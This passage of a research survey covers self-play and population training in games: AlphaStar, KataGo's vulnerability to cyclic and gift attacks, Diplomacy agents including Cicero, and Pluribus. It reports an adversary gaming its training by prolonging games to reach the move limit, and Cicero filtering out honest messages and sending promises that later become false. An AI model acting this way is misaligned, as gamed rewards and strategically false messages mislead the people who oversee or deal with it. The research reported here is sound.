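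Training against a population can keep a learner from getting stuck in a cycle. Suppose three strategies beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth beats all three. If the pool contains only the latest strategy, the learner can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever finding the fourth. Only the fourth strategy beats every member of a pool that contains all three. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups of strategies, which they rank by repeatedly finding the game's equilibrium and removing the strategies it uses.

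The population therefore needs to cover the styles of play at the agent's current level, and it can be smaller near the top, where there are fewer styles. Starting the agent at a higher level also reduces the need for variety, and Czarnecki and colleagues name search and imitation of people as ways to do this. This is consistent with AlphaZero, which used search and no pool of old opponents. But developers cannot use the theory to work out how many opponents to train, because measuring how many styles exist at each level would require exploring the entire game.

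The experiments used about 1,000 sampled strategies for each of several small games. A deliberately pessimistic learner repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its pool with the weakest strategy that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, while pools above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. Two of the exceptions were artificial games. In one that consists purely of cycles, no pool was large enough, and in Blotto, where players divide a budget among several contests, the number of styles kept growing with skill. The theory covers only symmetric two-player zero-sum games, so it gives no estimate for a negotiation in which both sides can gain.

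### OpenAI Five and later comparisons

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, did well with a simpler approach than AlphaStar's league. It trained mostly against its current self, with some games against past versions and no dedicated exploiters. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players, although with simplified rules, a limited choice of characters and hand-crafted rewards. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players still found exploits in it. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether a league would have removed those weaknesses.

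More recent studies give mixed evidence about the value of variety. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) compared two training methods in a cooperative game where observers help drones find and catch moving targets. The simpler method trained each agent separately alongside teammates that were also learning, while the other drew teammates at random from policies trained with three different algorithms. With an unfamiliar teammate, agents trained with the varied population averaged 175 points and the others 129, but LeRoy and Kolb judged the difference not statistically significant.

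This is weak evidence that variety does not help. LeRoy and Kolb based their judgement on overlapping standard deviations of 180 and 154 points and reported no formal test. With that much spread, a 45-point gap would be significant at the 5% level with about 110 independent episodes per method, ignoring differences between training runs. The varied population did need three times as many training steps in total. The study also tested teammates, who have no reason to search for an agent's weaknesses.

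*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reports a clearer gain in poker. The baseline agent trained only against a league of its strongest past versions. The new agent also trained against hand-written weak players and a wider range of past versions, and it could remember earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, it won about twice as much from weak players as the baseline did. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell by about half, so a large part of the gain depended on memory and not on the wider pool alone.

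Automated search can also improve the rule for choosing opponents. Li and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the part of PSRO that computes the mixture, keeping versions that reduced exploitability. The result was competitive with the best human designs across 18 games, and a simplified version performed better on games outside the training set. All of these games were small enough to compute exact best responses, which is impossible in StarCraft II.

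### What the ladder games did not test

AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net were strong, but they had little chance to study it because it played under anonymous accounts. DeepMind stopped an earlier evaluation after 50 games because the accounts were no longer anonymous. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that testing under these conditions does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation over repeated games. They report no test in which an opponent trained against the frozen final agent.

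The main exploiters were a partial substitute. Their performance fell during training, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. But each exploiter had at most 4 billion steps before it restarted, its targets kept changing, and a penalty discouraged it from straying far from human play. An attacker with a fixed target, more training and no such penalty might find weaknesses that the exploiters missed.

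Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who had lost 5–0 to a preliminary version of AlphaStar, said of the final version, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses." Researchers have since trained attackers against frozen Go programs, including some that had already been through repeated rounds of adversarial training.

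## KataGo: superhuman Go programs beaten by simple attacks

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. The programmer David Wu released it in 2019, and volunteers donate computing time to keep training it. It learns and searches much as AlphaZero does, with the rules of Go as its simulator and verifier. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Most amateurs can beat this opponent, but it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays much better than any human.

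### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues used victim-play, in which an adversary network trains by playing against a frozen version of KataGo, the "victim". The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, so that it learns to beat the victim rather than imitate it. The researchers could see the output of KataGo's network for any board position, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

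The adversary searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, except that at each of the victim's turns in the search tree, it samples a move from the victim's network. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own network because the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did this would prepare for replies the victim may never make. Sampling from the victim's network lets it plan to exploit the victim's likely blunders.

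An adversary with random weights would lose nearly every game against a superhuman opponent, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary was playing the latest network, they gradually let KataGo search more, measured in visits, the number of simulations the program runs before each move.

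The first weakness that victim-play found had more to do with scoring than strategy. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules that KataGo trained on, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, including stones that could not survive. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed too early and lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Human players would normally have removed the stray stones and given KataGo the win.

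The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this modified version. When the researchers repeated victim-play against the modified version, they found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

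In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which has few liberties and cannot escape. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

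With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Averaging over many positions does not remove the error, probably because most of them contain the same ring and the network's evaluations of them are wrong in the same way. The search would detect the danger only if it followed a line of play as far as the capture.

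The result is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture implies that such cycles should be rare near the highest level of skill in a game. Wang and colleagues treat their finding as evidence against this, but even KataGo may be far from that level in Go.

People can carry out the attack without a computer, so it doesn't depend on the adversary's arguably unfair advantage of consulting KataGo's network during the game. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

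Other Go programs are vulnerable too. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have since beaten both with cyclic attacks. Timbers and colleagues had separately trained an attacker that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica used 800 visits.

### Measuring robustness by what an attack costs

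A perfect Go program would never lose a winning position, but no practical program plays perfectly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes three less demanding standards. The first, human robustness, requires that no opponent can lead the program into a losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can almost always defend against the cyclic attack by capturing the group inside the ring.

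Another standard measures the training an attacker needs. For a program π with a fixed amount of search, it can be written as

R_p(π) = the least compute that trains an adversary to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

The adversary may not use more compute per move than π does. If p is 0.2, for example, R is the least training compute needed to produce an adversary that wins 80% of its games against π. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on R. At p = 0.5, R is at most the compute used to train π, since a copy of π wins half its games against π. An attack is therefore interesting if it takes much less compute than training π did.

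The remaining standard is how quickly extra search helps the victim against an adversary. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly it helps against a copy of the victim whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, it is not correcting its mistakes efficiently.

### Adding attack positions to self-play

Wu responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where such an attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

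Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of this training would remove the weakness. When they trained the adversary further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence, its win rate rose from 0% back to 92%. Wu's fixes worked against the particular attacks they targeted. One new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. After Wu added positions from its games to the training data, the same adversary won only 3% against the May 2024 network.

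But the researchers soon found another variant of the attack. They trained the 2023 adversary for a further 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), and the new adversary beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It builds a larger, more oblong ring, which is only a minor change to a human.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. After training with 6% of the victim's compute, the adversary had learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

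The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo plays a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary arranges the board so that the exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life.

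KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Even if the recapture had been legal, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. Unlike the cyclic attack, the gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more, probably because the mistake becomes visible after only a few moves. After Wu added examples to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

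The adversary also found a loophole in its own training. Games that reached a move limit were scored from the unfinished board, and the adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until 59% of them hit the limit. The researchers first counted these games as losses for the adversary, which reduced the share to 22%. They then penalised them more than any normal loss, and the behaviour stopped.

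### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on known attacks cannot prepare a program for undiscovered ones, so Tseng and colleagues tried iterated adversarial training, which alternately trains an adversary against the latest victim and the victim against the new adversary. This resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiters, but with one attacker at a time.

Training began with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits. It also avoided the forgetting that occurs in plain self-play and kept beating earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from every previous round.

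After nine rounds of defence, the researchers trained a final adversary against the finished victim. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 26% as much compute as the victim's, including the training of the earlier adversaries it descended from. All the adversaries used rings, but they varied the ring's size, its location and especially the group inside it. The network had to learn to defend against many of these variations separately, although a person who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them.

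The final adversary had benefited from training against the intermediate victims. To test the defence against an adversary without that advantage, the researchers trained another one from the same early, non-cyclic version that had led to the gift attack. It never played the intermediate victims but still learned a cyclic attack. Using less than 5% of the victim's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

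The 5% figure understates the compute used for the attack relative to the defence, because the victim's total of about 28,300 GPU-days includes almost 21,700 for the original KataGo network, as well as the compute used to train the earlier adversaries. The victim's own nine rounds of defensive training took 282 GPU-days, while the new adversary took 1,401, about five times as many. An attacker can use far less compute than it takes to build a superhuman Go program, but still needs much more than the defender needs to block a known attack.

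The defended network was also weaker than the original. When both used 4,096 visits of search, the original 2022 network beat the defended one in 66% of games. Some of this loss of strength may come from the simplified settings that the researchers used for self-play.

### Replacing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, as do the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compare distant parts of the board within a single layer.

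Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play, without using KataGo games. Training took 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, the transformer reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. The cyclic adversary, after further training, beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

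This shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. However, the transformer was trained much less than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. This design improved playing strength and significantly reduced the original cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70.44%, but it did not eliminate the weakness. KataGo had also resisted that adversary until the adversary was trained further and the attack worked again.

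The table lists the main attacks as Tseng and colleagues report them. Their estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate, so the table lists the original attack as having used 10% of KataGo's compute, compared with 14% in the earlier paper.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's win rate (victim's visits per move) | Adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's |
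|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final adversary | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
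| After nine rounds of defence | New adversary | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last figure is so high because it includes all the compute used to train the original adversary, while the transformer took little compute to train. The additional training against the transformer used about 73% as much compute as training the transformer did.

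### Is self-play to blame?

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. They suggest that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither tends to attack or defend it. They then rarely play out the capture that would correct this error, so their games reinforce it.

Wu offers a somewhat different explanation in an interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group in Go is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. This rule of thumb fails when a group loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes can then keep it alive. Such loops are rare in KataGo's training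 games, so the network applies patterns it learned from ordinary groups. People can also get this wrong at first but usually understand it after a few examples.

In both accounts, the network loses because it lacks experience with rings, but the remedies differ. If the main problem is that its training opponent is too similar to itself, a varied population might discover the attack during training and remove the weakness. If the network generalises poorly from the examples it sees, a population would have to produce a huge number of variations. The nine-round experiment somewhat supports the second explanation, because the victim played many games against ring-building adversaries and still lost to new kinds of ring. However, those adversaries all descended from the same original, so they were not a very varied population.

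In a related example from ordinary play, Ryan Li opened one of the transformer's games against professionals with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence that earlier Go programs had handled badly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of game records, KataGo had overcome this weakness by training on hand-made positions, but the transformer, which had not trained on them, seems to have had it too. Self-play can evidently leave the same gap in separately trained programs, even in an opening that professionals know.

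A direct test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population and then attack it with the same budget. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying policy-space response oracles or the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates equilibrium play in the board game Stratego. They did not run this experiment, so the role of self-play remains a hypothesis.

### Could enough training fix it?

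Some evidence suggests that adversarial training makes attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate against the defended KataGo than against the original, and thought it "plausible" that much more training could make attacks take too much compute to find. Two adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained to test the nine-round defence won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had kept winning as KataGo's search increased.

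More defence does not always increase the compute needed to find an attack, however. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 GPU-days of further training, while the one that beat the December 2023 network had needed 1,098. Tseng and colleagues think the slower run may have started down an unproductive path. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, so an adversary that stops improving doesn't prove that the victim is safe.

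Finding new attacks is the main bottleneck. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks could eventually provide enough examples for a full defence. They also propose letting the victim keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness.

Wu is more doubtful that training on examples is enough. He told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". A ring can have different numbers of liberties, different kinds of eyes, and several neighbouring groups racing to capture one another. These features combine in so many ways that some failures are likely to remain even after extensive training.

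Since these experiments, KataGo has gained an experimental feature that helps it reuse what it finds during analysis. The release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe the feature, which dates from October 2025. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program is much more likely to see that move when the user returns to an earlier position. This can help someone studying a game, but the user has to explore the right line first, and the feature is off by default.

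KataGo's May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, and the project released transformer networks for general use that summer. AI Sensei, an online Go analysis service, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. This is encouraging for ordinary games, but it is not a test against an adversary trained to beat the networks. The transformer that lost to the cyclic attack in 2024 was considerably weaker than KataGo, so its defeat does not establish how the new networks would do.

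## Cicero: why self-play in Diplomacy needed human data

Chess, Go and StarCraft II set two players against each other, so AlphaZero, AlphaStar and KataGo could win without an ally. Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, has seven players. Each starts with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and can promise one another anything. They then reveal their orders simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

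Much of the bargaining concerns support. An army usually needs another unit's support to take a defended province, and that unit can belong to another player. The support order has to name the exact move, so if Italy supports an Austrian attack on Bulgaria and Austria attacks Greece instead, the support has no effect.

A program can apply Diplomacy's rules and score the result, so researchers have an exact simulator and verifier. If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides that by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%. Much of the research uses no-press Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

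### DORA: self-play without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders per turn, so one network proposes a short list of candidates for each player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. Because everyone moves at once, the program searches one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. Training then shifts the proposals towards that equilibrium. To find moves the network would not propose, the program also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in a good candidate and keeps the new version if it scores better.

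DORA first played a two-player variant, France against Austria, which is zero-sum and so has the minimax guarantee in principle. It averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck, even though they could practise against it beforehand. But like KataGo, it was exploitable despite beating top humans. When Bakhtin and colleagues froze DORA and trained exploiters against it, the best exploiter won 90.5% of games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for additional candidate moves during play.

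In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. They used two earlier agents, DipNet and SearchBot. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which was trained on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot added a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. The last row of the table shows an agent that started from human games and improved its value estimates through self-play, while its move proposals stayed fixed.

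| Single agent | Score among six DipNets | Score among six SearchBots | Score among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% (from a second training run) |
| Human start, then self-play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A single DORA agent scored below an equal one-seventh share against six SearchBots, but a single SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs. Agents from two separate DORA training runs also did badly against each other. An agent from one run scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the numbers were reversed. A difference in skill cannot explain this, because each agent did badly when it was outnumbered.

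The likely explanation is that each run settled on its own conventions. Two allies may both benefit from attacking a third player, but they still have to agree on where to attack and whose unit will support whose. Any convention for this works among agents that share it. This is a much larger version of MacQueen and Wright's matching game, in which separately trained agents can end up earning nothing together. More self-play makes an agent better at its own conventions without teaching it those of its human opponents.

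### Penalising moves that people would not make

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a planning method called piKL that looks for high-scoring moves but penalises those that people rarely play. It first needs a network that imitates human games. For each player, the planner then maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

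Here π is the player's policy for the current turn, u(π) is its expected score given what the other players do, and τ(a) is the probability that the human imitation network gives to move a. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when π matches τ and grows as π favours moves that are unlikely under τ. The weight λ sets how strongly D is penalised.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best π gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C. People choose A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, and the moves' expected scores are 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30.

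| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| 0.003 | about 0% | about 0% | almost 100% |

With a large λ, the planner nearly copies people and usually plays A. At λ = 0.03 it plays B most often, which scores better and is still a fairly common human choice. At λ = 0.003 it plays C. The penalty for always playing C is λ · log(1/0.01), or about 4.6λ. This is 0.46 when λ is 0.1, far more than the 0.10 that C gains over A, but only 0.014 when λ is 0.003.

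In a real game, each move's score depends on what the other players do. The planner therefore recalculates all players' policies many times and averages the results, much as fictitious play does, so that each policy accounts for the others.

Jacob and colleagues found that with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the planner predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and also predicted people better. A mild penalty improved play among human-like opponents, perhaps because the planner anticipated their moves more realistically. DORA's most probable order matched the human player's only 29.1% of the time.

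Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added this penalty to self-play and trained an agent called Diplodocus. During planning, Diplodocus samples λ from a range of values to model players who differ in how closely they follow human habits. It chooses its own move with a very small λ, so it can plan for human-like play from others while playing better moves itself.

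The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, each game with one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent trained only to beat the imitation model averaged 23%. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that, with a standard error of about 4 points, they cannot be certain of the gap between that agent and Diplodocus or conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Diplodocus's lead over that agent was clearer in games among programs, where Diplodocus averaged 28–29% and the other agent 18%.

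Starting from human games was not enough without the penalty. An agent that first learned to imitate humans and then trained through ordinary self-play drifted from human moves and averaged only 15% in the games among programs. AlphaStar had used a similar penalty to help it explore and maintain varied strategies. In Diplomacy, the penalty also keeps the agent's conventions close to those of its potential allies.

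### Cicero: tying messages to planned moves

In full Diplomacy, players can also talk freely. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero, from Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, was the first agent to play this version at a human level. Training a language model to imitate players' messages would teach it how people talk, but not which agreements to seek. Cicero therefore plans its moves separately and gives the plan to the language model.

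The team fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. The model received the conversation, the state of the board, and an "intent", a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. If the intent includes Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model tends to write a message asking for that support.

Human players had not labelled their messages with intents, so the researchers had to infer them. The orders players eventually gave were unreliable labels, since the sender might have been lying or changed plans later. The team instead trained another model on exchanges that a lie detector classified as truthful. For each message, they used this model to predict the orders that would follow if the conversation ended there. They also appended an artificial agreement to the conversation so that the prediction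 would more closely match what the message proposed. On a small test set, the resulting intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During play, Cicero's half of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. The recipient's half is the move that helps Cicero most among those the recipient seems likely to accept. Cicero's messages are therefore mostly honest when sent. However, Cicero recomputes its plan after each message it sends or receives and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn, so an honest message can later become false.

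Expert players judged messages for 126 game situations. Adding both intents and information about the board raised the share of messages that fitted the position from 62% to 87%, the share that fitted the agent's plan from 76% to 93%, and the share rated notably high quality from 21% to 37%.

### How messages change the plan

Cicero's planner uses the same penalty as piKL, but its imitation model also takes the conversation as input. If a player has promised to retreat, the model gives a retreat a higher probability, and the planner weighs this against an estimate of how much the player would gain by doing something else. Cicero does not separately classify messages as true or false.

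In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, the planner predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, so Cicero pulls back too. If England answers angrily, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, so Cicero sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. If England accepts on the condition that France abandons two defended provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves its armies on the coast, because the full concession would make it too vulnerable.

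Finally, Cicero chooses the move a that maximizes u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003. This is the smallest λ in the table above, so the chosen move can differ greatly from human habits in return for even a slightly higher u(a). The planner uses larger values of λ when predicting the other players' moves.

Self-play trained Cicero to estimate how good each position was. These games contained no messages, because simulating conversations in millions of them would have taken too much computation. Instead, the researchers penalised departures from a model of all seven players' combined moves in human games. Since those players had talked to one another, the model reflected the coordination that their conversations produced. Human data therefore taught Cicero how conversation affects people's moves, as well as supplying its language.

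### Message filters and league results

The language model still made mistakes, such as proposing impossible moves or contradicting its own intent. The researchers trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, and together these caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter rejected messages that made the intended moves less likely, and it caught 65% of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting the intent.

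An honest message could warn a player that Cicero planned to attack them, so a third filter used the planner to predict how all the players would respond to each message and rejected those that lowered Cicero's expected score. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the accepted message to the rejected one 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

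Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that its score was more than double its opponents' 12.4%, but this ratio is larger partly because the players share the points, so a strong player's score automatically lowers the others'. The result is strong, although 40 games leave considerable uncertainty about Cicero's exact rank.

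The league used five-minute negotiation periods, which helped hide Cicero's mistakes because people also write hurriedly and contradict themselves under time pressure. Opponents also could not study Cicero's habits across games, because usernames were hidden during play. Cicero considered how a message would affect moves in the current turn, but not how it might affect trust later in the game. A player who knew how the planner worked might send messages designed to produce false predictions, but the league did not test this.

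### Why Pluribus needed no human data

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker without using any human games. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained its basic strategy with a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds up these differences over many hands and chooses actions with high totals more often. Training took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. During play, Pluribus also searches for a better strategy for the current hand.

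With more than two players, this method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and players who follow different equilibria can still do badly against one another, as in the majority game. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus nevertheless beat groups of five professionals across 10,000 hands. The groups were drawn from 13 players who had each won more than $1 million. Individual professionals also played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus and lost overall. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, so any weakness would have stayed the same while the professionals played thousands of hands looking for one.

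Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may have worked in poker because the game offers few opportunities to cooperate. A poker player can bet well without anyone else making a matching move, and the rules forbid alliances. MacQueen and Wright's result for many-player games that are close to a set of separate two-player contests is consistent with this explanation. In Diplomacy, an order supporting another player's move is useless unless that player makes the move, so an agent whose conventions are unfamiliar to the other players loses much of its strength. Whether self-play works therefore depends less on the number of players than on how much they need to coordinate.

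### Brown on self-play since Cicero

Noam Brown, who worked on Pluribus, DORA and Cicero and later joined OpenAI, is a prominent sceptic of simple analogies between AlphaZero and language models. A 2025 podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, includes a segment on why self-play breaks down beyond Go and chess. The newsletter *Noam Brown's interview with Latent.space* quotes his warning that outside two-player zero-sum games "you're going to end up with really weird behavior." He also objects that a "very defensive policy" is undesirable in those settings. An equilibrium strategy in poker protects a player from any opponent, but an agent that only protects itself would miss most of the benefit of cooperation.

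Brown repeated the point in a lecture at Berkeley in October 2025. According to a listener's notes, *Lecture 06* (2025), he said people's intuitions about self-play come too much from Go and chess. He compared language models with AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, then used search, and finally improved through self-play. Language models have counterparts to the first two stages in their training on human text and their long chains of reasoning, but he thought they still lacked the third. Researchers had already tried self-play with language models by then, so he presumably meant sustained improvement like AlphaGo Zero's.

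His argument is compatible with self-play for language models. Diplodocus and Cicero both improved through self-play once the researchers had added a model of human behaviour. But his argument does mean that developers have to decide whom the agent should cooperate with and obtain data about how those partners behave, because that data can't be derived from the rules of the game.

### General language models at Diplomacy

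*SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested language models that were not built for Diplomacy on a minimal single-player version of the game. Only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish it. Even o1-mini, which did fairly well at tic-tac-toe, failed to attack other units to gain supply centres. The models that failed had trouble with basic play even without having to handle other players' conventions.

The way researchers describe the board to the model also matters. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) repeatedly revised a text description of the game until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably play full games, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. The models in both evaluations are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models play.

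*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for no-press Diplomacy. Each training example pairs the board and the orders already chosen with the next order and an estimate of its value. The model can therefore choose orders one unit at a time instead of selecting from a huge number of complete combinations.

None of these evaluations shows what would happen if a general language model learned Diplomacy through self-play. Such a model would start with many human conventions from its training text and would already write in language people understand. But the Diplomacy agent that started from human games and then trained without a penalty lost many of the human conventions it began with. A language model could drift in the same way if its training rewarded only success with copies of itself.

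## Deal or No Deal: self-play in negotiation dialogue

Deal or No Deal is a bargaining game in which two players exchange messages to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. Both can gain from a good division, but they compete over who gets more. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) adapted the game from an earlier bargaining task and trained neural networks to play it in ordinary English.

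A game has five to seven items, and each player's values add up to 10 points. Lewis and colleagues print a dialogue from a game with these values:

| Item | Number | Value of each to A | Value of each to B |
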